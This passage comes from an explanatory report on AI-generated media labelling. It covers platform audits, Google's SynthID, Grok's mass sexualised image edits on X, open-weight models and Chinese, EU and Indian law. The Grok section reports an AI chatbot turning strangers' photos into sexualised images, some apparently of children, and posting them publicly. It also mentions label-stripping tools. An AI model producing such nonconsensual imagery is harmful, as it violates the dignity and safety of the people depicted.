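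When OpenAI closed the service, everyone lost the ability to make new videos in the app on the same day. The company could not recall copies that people had already posted elsewhere.

### How many marked files platforms label

A record attached to a file informs viewers only if the platform that receives the file keeps the record, reads it and displays the result. Journalists and researchers have tested how often this happens.

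The Washington Post generated one clip with Sora, checked that it carried the attached record, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube gave viewers a notice, "Altered or synthetic content", and they had to open the description to see it. One clip is a tiny sample, but each platform processes ordinary uploads in much the same way, so a second clip would probably have lost its record too.

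Indicator, which had investigated Inception Point's podcasts, ran a larger test the same month with 516 posts on five platforms. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. In 2025, the research group AI Forensics instead examined TikTok and Instagram search results and counted how much of the AI-generated imagery in them carried a label.

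| Audit | Sample | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora clip on eight platforms | One platform of eight |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 posts (33%); the best platform, Pinterest, managed 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% (15 of 105 images) |
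| AI Forensics, 2025 | AI imagery in search results | TikTok about half; Instagram 23%, but of only 13 posts |

Indicator's test was easy because its reporters did nothing to hide the files' origin. The rates for deliberately altered files must be lower.

Platforms were not always at fault for missing labels, because they can't read a record that the model's provider never attached. In the March test, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every file from OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* by IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry. Meta, however, did not seem to be attaching records to images and videos from its meta.ai site, although it sits on the steering committee of the coalition behind the format.

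People who doubt a clip often can't check with the provider whether its model made it. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors covering 13 companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of those detectors.

### YouTube and Google's own models

Google owns YouTube and makes video models such as Veo. It marks Veo clips with SynthID, a watermark in the picture itself. The watermark stays in place when a platform strips the file's attached record, as all eight platforms did. Google has the software that reads SynthID, so it can recognise a Veo clip without a rival's cooperation.

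YouTube's results are poorer than this suggests. In October 2025 Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own AI tools. In March 2026 YouTube labelled all the OpenAI files but only about half of the files overall. If OpenAI, Google and Meta each supplied a third of the files, OpenAI's account for 33 of those 50 percentage points, and Google's and Meta's for the other 17. Even if all 17 points came from Google's files, YouTube recognised only about half of its owner's videos. This is a rough estimate, because Indicator may not have used equal numbers. Indicator did find that Google was attaching records more consistently than before.

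Other companies that own both a generator and a platform have mixed records. In October 2025, TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Meta's Instagram labelled the smallest share in March. Common ownership makes synthetic media easier to recognise, but it doesn't give the owner a reason to label it. If labels put viewers off a video and customers off the tool that made it, one company bears both losses. TikTok's in-app tool is the best evidence for common ownership because it shows that a company can label its own output when it chooses to.

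YouTube applies most of its other controls as a distributor, whichever company's model made the video. Uploaders must disclose realistic synthetic media. In October 2025 YouTube opened a likeness-detection tool to creators in its Partner Program. A creator proves their identity with an official document and a short video of their face. YouTube's software then searches uploads for that face, and the creator can ask YouTube to remove videos that imitate them. The tool began with faces, but YouTube had announced in 2024 that it was building one to find AI imitations of singers' voices.

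Sora's cameos and YouTube's tool enforce the same consent rule at different times. OpenAI asked for consent before it made the video, so the person depicted did not have to search for it or report it. With YouTube's tool, that person has to search for and report videos that strangers may already have watched, but the tool can find clips from models that have no consent rule.

YouTube also acts on outside reports. It banned six channels and stopped paying four others after Indicator wrote about AI-generated videos of fake verdicts and fake lawyers, according to Indicator's *AI labels*. YouTube already had the files, the account histories and two kinds of mark, but it still needed a journalist to point out the channels.

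### Grok on X

Common ownership did much more harm at X. In late 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, owned X and made the chatbot Grok, which has a public account there. Users could ask Grok to edit a stranger's photograph to show the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. OpenAI had largely prevented such edits by restricting uploads of realistic pictures of people. On X the photographs were already posted, and Grok could edit them without the subject's consent.

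Image requests to Grok surged on December 31, 2025, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to January 8, against 311,762 in the nine days before. They took 525,000 images from the first week of January and used one AI model to pick out those containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

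The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached a higher figure. It classed 12,995 (65%) of a random sample of 20,000 images from 11 days of Grok's output as sexualised, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reported. Scaled up to about 4.6 million images, that share gives three million. The group counted men and children as well as women, and anyone in underwear or swimwear, which probably explains much of the difference. A third study, by AI Forensics, started from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and found that 53% of the Grok images it analysed showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly.

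By all three methods, roughly half of what Grok was posting was sexualised. These figures don't measure the number of victims, because one person may appear in many images, and the figures could include images of invented characters or of users who asked to see themselves in swimming trunks.

The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample of 20,000, which scales up to about 23,000. With so few images, chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. The low end of that range would still mean one image every 50 seconds for 11 days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least" 23,000, which treats a middle estimate as a minimum.

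On January 8 X limited Grok's image creation on its platform to paying users, and the number of images immediately fell sharply. The following week X said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rule did not cover Grok's own app or website. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit deepfakes were still on the platform.

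X had little commercial reason to hurry. During the surge, its head of product announced that engagement was the highest in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

A distributor can normally refuse to carry what a careless provider's AI tools produce. Comcast and Viamedia, for example, could drop the advertisement about Marsha Blackburn regardless of which tool had made it. On X, however, the company that should have refused the images had also generated them.

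### Regulators and app stores

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal case a week later. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new limits but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong. On January 26, the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

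Both cases are about X, the distributor. In February Ofcom explained the limits of Britain's Online Safety Act for AI chatbots. The Act was written mainly for services where people share or search for material, so it fits an image that Grok posts in public much better than one it makes for a single user in private. Here common ownership did help regulators, because X is a large platform with legal duties. If xAI had sold the same generator only as a separate app, European officials would have had fewer legal duties to enforce.

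X did not treat Grok as covered by those duties. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found no mention of Grok in the three annual risk reports that X has produced under the EU's Digital Services Act. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to assess it. The argument is persuasive, since otherwise any platform could avoid the duty by calling its generator a separate product. The Commission had not decided the case by December 3, 2026, more than ten months after opening it. X itself had cut the number of images about a week after the surge began.

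App stores could act faster, and in January three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores. Removal would have stopped new downloads, but it would not have closed Grok's website or deleted the app from phones that already had it. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the standalone app was reportedly still undressing pictures of real people after X changed its rules. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok altogether.

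In September 2026 Ofcom increased pressure on the platforms where copies circulate, warning technology companies that they had weeks to introduce safeguards against the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes. These safeguards matter to people whose altered photographs have left X, because changes to Grok will not remove copies from other sites.

### Models that nobody supervises

A company that is reluctant to restrict its model can still do so later, as xAI partly did. The developer of an open-weight model loses this ability at release, because nobody can recall the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, once people have downloaded them. Farid told 404 Media that OpenAI was decent at using safeguards, but that it was "just a matter of time before someone else releases a model without these safeguards".

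OpenAI's tests suggest that Sora would have few protections if its weights were published. The test videos came from a version of Sora that didn't refuse requests, and separate software did the blocking. Someone running a downloaded model wouldn't need to install that software. OpenAI was able to shut down the Sora app on April 26, but if it had published the weights, people would still be making videos with the model.

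A developer has some influence over what a model can generate before releasing it. OpenAI filtered explicit material out of Sora's training data, and a model trained on few examples of something usually generates it badly. But people who have a model's weights can train it further on material they choose. They can't undo refusals and filters on a company's servers this way.

How much this gap matters depends on what share of the synthetic media people see comes from such models, which the platform audits don't measure. Every file in Indicator's March test came from Google, Meta or OpenAI, so the best rate, 67%, applies to large companies that had promised to help. In music the large providers may matter most, since Tidal attributed 94% of its tagged tracks to Suno. Intimate images are a harder case, because the people who make them have the strongest reason to use a model without rules. At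 its peak in 2023, more than two years before Grok's surge, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, according to researchers cited by Conger and colleagues.

Someone who finds her face in a clip made with an openly shared model has no provider to complain to, but she can ask YouTube and every other site that has a copy to take it down.

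## Labelling duties in Chinese and European law

China and the European Union both require model providers to mark what their systems generate. Chinese law also requires online platforms to look for the mark, and to label a suspicious video that lacks one. Under EU law, only the largest platforms are expected to do something similar, and only as one of several ways to reduce risk.

In August 2025 Wang Hao, who runs a bed and breakfast in the Chinese city of Lanzhou, posted an AI-generated video celebrating his "new Maybach". Many people congratulated him, and "old friends" called to ask for loans, according to *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Wang actually owned a van worth less than a tenth as much. The video had no visible label identifying it as AI-generated, and Chinese law did not yet require one.

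### What a Chinese provider adds to the video

The *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), took effect on September 1, 2025. A mandatory national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), gives the technical details.

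If Wang made the same video today with a Chinese generator, the provider would have to put a visible label at an edge or corner of the opening picture, stating that AI generated or synthesised the video. The label must stay on screen for at least two seconds, with letters at least 5% as tall as the picture's shorter side, or 54 pixels on a phone video 1,080 pixels wide. The provider doesn't have to repeat the label later, so Wang could remove it by trimming the first two seconds. For audio, the provider can use a spoken notice or a rhythm of short and long sounds that spells "AI" in Morse code.

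The provider must also write a hidden record into the file's metadata. The record contains an indication of whether AI made the content, the provider's name and a unique number for the item. It has further fields for the platform that later carries the video. The rules encourage providers to add a watermark but do not require one, which is a weakness because converting a file can delete its metadata.

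Signing the record is optional too, so people can forge it as well as delete it. Someone could add a false record to genuine footage of a police beating, and a platform that trusted the record would tell viewers that the footage was made by AI. Article 10 of the Measures forbids fabricating labels, but a platform would need other evidence to detect the forgery.

Wang could also ask for a copy without the visible label. Article 9 of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025, AGORA's English text) says the provider may supply one if its terms make clear that he is now responsible for labelling, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The article makes no exception for the hidden record. In *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, the research group OCPL reviewed ten months of enforcement and found that some providers sell watermark-free output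 as a premium feature. OpenAI did much the same with Sora's "pro" plan.

### What the platform has to check

When Wang uploads the video to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, Article 6 requires the platform to check the file and label it according to what it finds. The standard gives each result a number, which goes into the hidden record.

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers | Value in the record |
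|---|---|---|
| A hidden record that identifies the video as AI-generated | The video is AI-generated | 1 |
| No record, but the uploader declares the use of AI | The video may be AI-generated | 2 |
| No record or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that the video is AI-generated | 3 |

The platform then adds its own name and reference number to the record. If Wang declares that he used AI, viewers see a weaker statement than they would if the record were intact, even though he knows best how he made the video. The scale is still sensible because it shows viewers what kind of evidence supports the label. Spotify and Apple Music do not offer listeners this grading.

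If Douyin wrongly writes a 3, the code for suspected AI-generated content, into the metadata of a genuine video, and somebody downloads the file with that metadata intact, the next platform to receive it may also label it as suspected without examining the video itself.

The duty to check applies to online platforms generally, regardless of size, and covers sound as well as pictures. Xinhua reported that Ximalaya, an audio service that carries podcasts, adds spoken disclaimers and text warnings. Article 7 also requires app stores to ask, before listing an app, whether it offers generative AI and, if it does, to check its labelling materials.

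### What enforcement has achieved

Xinhua reported that by early 2026 the main Chinese AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items, and leading social media platforms more than 220 million. In September Beijing's regulator reported 597 billion items labelled when generated and more than 800 million labelled during distribution, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026). The regulator also said that the 68 companies could largely recognise one another's labels.

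Most of those billions are probably chatbot answers. China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, so 150 billion items over four months comes to about 2.4 per user per day. These totals also don't give the share of AI-generated videos that carry a label, because nobody has counted the unlabelled ones.

The removal figures cover other offences as well as missing labels. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, but the violations included invented incidents and impersonation. A separate campaign on short videos had removed more than 520,000 by May, according to Yicai Global (2026), and it targeted staged scenes as well as AI. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives the largest figure, 5.61 million items, which also includes violent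 and vulgar material.

Platforms often correct a video's label without removing the video. China Daily (2026) reported that six platforms had relabelled about 600,000 videos and removed 37,000 by March 2026. In May the CAC told all platforms to make uploaders label short videos before publishing them, with AI-generated material as one of six categories, according to MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026). Uploaders can still choose a false label, but they can no longer skip the question, as musicians can on Spotify.

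The best independent evidence suggests that the checks miss a lot. OCPL found that unlabelled AI videos still circulated on major platforms after several campaigns, while platforms wrongly flagged human creators. Xinhua's reporters found tools for removing AI labels from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and custom services for thousands of yuan. Article 10 bans such tools, but sellers were advertising them openly. Shen Yulin, of a provincial computing centre, told Xinhua that a video that one platform must label may pass another's checks after a simple change of format.

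Xinhua also reported research from Xi'an Jiaotong University that found users' scepticism toward unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40% since the rules took effect. This is a mixed result because unfamiliar content includes genuine footage.

### A platform that could not explain its decision

A user named Tang posted an answer of about 200 characters on an online platform. It said that a holiday job would not earn readers much money but might broaden their outlook, and that a long holiday was a good time to learn to drive. The platform decided that the text contained unlabelled AI content, hid it and barred Tang from posting for a day. He appealed to the platform without success, then sued.

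The case appears in the Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of model cases on AI. The court held that the platform was entitled to check for AI because Tang had accepted its terms. Normally, a user who disputes a finding should offer some initial evidence, such as drafts or source files. But a short answer typed on the spot usually has no drafts, so the court thought it unreasonable to ask Tang for any.

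The burden of explanation then fell on the platform, which controlled the detector and judged its results. The platform submitted its algorithm's official registration, which had no clear connection to Tang's post. Its human reviewers had looked for very obvious human emotion, a test the court found unscientific and unpersuasive. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the violation from its records. The platform appealed, then withdrew the appeal.

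Tang relied on his contract with the platform because the Measures do not provide an appeal for wrongly labelled work. According to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing*, such cases guide other courts but do not bind them, and China's supreme court has not adopted this one. A wrongly accused film-maker might also do worse than Tang, because a court would probably expect original footage, which many people delete.

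### The same video under the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides labelling duties between the provider of an AI system and the deployer, meaning whoever uses it. The provider of a video generator offered in Europe must mark its videos in a form that software can read and make them detectable as AI-generated. The marking must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. Unlike the Chinese standard, the Act does not require the provider to put a label on the screen.

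Viewers would depend on Wang to tell them that the video was AI-generated. The EU AI Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which it defines as AI-generated or manipulated media that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A convincing Maybach on a real street would probably qualify. But the Act does not treat someone as a deployer when the use is personal and non-professional, so Wang would have no duty to disclose if he posted the video to impress his friends. If he posted it to advertise his bed and breakfast, he would have to tell viewers by the time they first saw it. A film or an obvious satire needs only a lighter disclosure that doesn't spoil the work.

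The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law that amended the AI Act, appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but kept August 2, 2026 as the starting date for Article 50, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms. The exception was the provider's duty to mark AI-generated content. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that generators on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply, while newer ones had to comply at once. Suno and Google's Veo were both on the market before August 2, so any audit of their marks from before December 2 would have predated the duty.

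The European Commission published the final code of practice on marking and labelling on June 10. Independent experts wrote it (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026), and it is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies can follow it to meet Article 50 or comply another way, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

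Companies that break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *AI Act update* by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with turnover above €500 million. FEDIL adds that nobody has to label content published before the rules applied. In China, by contrast, the CAC plans to make platforms label old short videos as well.

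### Large platforms and other distributors in Europe

Article 50 does not bind a company that only carries someone else's video. Indicator observed in a 2025 review of the rules that regulators had mostly focused on the developers of generators. Platforms' duties come instead from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. Article 35 of the DSA lists measures they may take, including marking realistic deepfakes prominently and giving users an easy way to declare them.

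A very large platform is therefore not automatically in breach when it misses one video. Regulators would have to show that its efforts as a whole were inadequate, as the Commission has been trying to do with Grok and X since January. The definition of a deepfake is also hard to apply. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of AI labels on social media, turned the Commission's guidance into four criteria. The researchers who applied them to real posts reached only moderate agreement on some criteria before discussing their differences.

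The Commission has put YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X on its list of very large platforms. Music streaming services, podcast hosts and television stations generally are not on it. Apple's App Store is on the list, but Apple Music is not, so Apple's "Made With AI" tags and Deezer's labels are company policy. A broadcaster would have to disclose a deepfake that it generated itself, as its deployer, but Article 50 does not require it to ask whether an agency's commercial contains one.

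The DSA offers stronger protection when a platform makes a mistake. A platform that restricts a post must give the user its reasons and state whether it used automated tools. All but the smallest platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months after the decision, and may not use software alone to decide them. The user can then go to an independent dispute body. The Commission's public database of these decisions lists labelling as a restriction, so these rules probably cover wrong AI labels.

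*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media rules, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that offered an appeal to people whose human-made work had been mislabelled as AI-generated. TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube told users that they could not remove an AI label themselves.

### India's deadlines

India, like China, has put duties on both the companies that offer generators and the platforms that carry synthetic media. Its amended Information Technology Rules, in force since February 20, 2026, require generator companies to label synthetic media prominently and embed a permanent record of its origin where technically feasible. Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders to declare synthetic media before publication, use technical tools to check the answer, and label whatever they confirm is synthetic. A platform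 that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic media through risks losing its legal protection from liability for users' posts. India's rules set the shortest deadlines for removal, with three hours to obey a court or government order, down from 36, and two hours to act on a complaint about intimate images, down from 24. Three hours leaves little time to question an order, so a platform will usually remove the material first.

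### When the provider does not comply

In April 2026 the CAC announced that local regulators had summoned the operators of three products owned by ByteDance, Douyin's parent company, for failing to label AI content effectively. The regulators ordered the operators of CapCut (a video editor), Catbox (a character app) and Dreamina (a generator) to fix the problem, issued warnings and penalised the responsible staff, according to Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*. The penalties are hard to predict because Article 13 of the Measures only refers regulators to other laws.

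If Dreamina had failed to label a video, Douyin would still have had to ask the uploader about AI and look for traces of it. In Europe, the provider would risk a larger and more clearly defined fine, but no later company would have to check for the mark if the video went to a podcast app or a small video site.

Openly shared models widen the difference. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover Article 50, so their developers must build in marking, but a person who runs the model at home can switch the marking off. Someone who does this for personal use breaks no disclosure rule in Europe. In China, the same person would have to declare the video as AI-generated when uploading it, and the platform would have to look for traces of AI generation if they lied.

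China's system also makes it easy for regulators to test each company. They can test a platform by uploading a file with an intact record and seeing whether the platform labels it, as journalists did with C2PA records on Western platforms. They can test a provider by generating a file and checking it for the record. In Europe a platform that fails the first test has not broken a specific rule. The CAC said inspections had found ByteDance's failures, so there is no evidence yet that platforms expose careless providers. ByteDance would have little reason to have Douyin report Dreamina.

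### Tracing and censorship

The objection to China's system is that the record also helps the state find people. The item number lets a provider look up which account made a video, and Chinese law requires online services to verify users' identities, so tracing a satirist would be as fast as tracing a source of fake news. The Xi'an Jiaotong researchers reported that in one cross-border investigation into AI-generated fake news, the time needed to trace responsibility fell from an average of 72 hours to 12.

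Chinese regulators act against more than fraud and impersonation. Jiang (2026) reported in *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* that in June 2026 the CAC penalised accounts that had used AI to spread false information about the armed forces, partly because the posts had damaged the military's image. In Montana, a federal judge blocked a deepfake law from applying to a political committee, probably in part because the law focused on harm to a candidate's reputation. Chinese courts are unlikely to give the military's critics similar protection.

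Much of the censorship would happen without labels. In December 2026 China's broadcasting regulator announced that it had removed nearly 500,000 microdramas, serials told in episodes of a few minutes. Landymore (2026), in *China Declares War on AI Slop, Deletes a Year’s Worth of Microdramas*, reports that 280,000 were removed for being formulaic, 195,000 for vulgarity and another 42,000 for using people's faces or voices without permission. More than 90% of the microdramas released that year were AI-generated, but the regulator could object to their plots, such as those about domineering chief executives, without a hidden record of AI use.

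The labelling rules also give platforms that fear penalties for missing AI content a reason to flag too much as suspected AI, and a "suspected" label on real footage of a protest could discredit it without anyone ordering its removal. A right to an explanation like the one Tang won would help with both problems, but the explanation comes after most viewers have moved on.

To warn viewers, a platform needs only the field that holds a 1, 2 or 3. The item number identifies the source. European lawmakers could therefore require platforms to read and keep providers' marks, and to label what they find, without making anyone attach a number that can be traced to an account. The police would then also lose a quick way to trace fraudsters, and would have to ask the provider to search its own files, as OpenAI could do with Sora.
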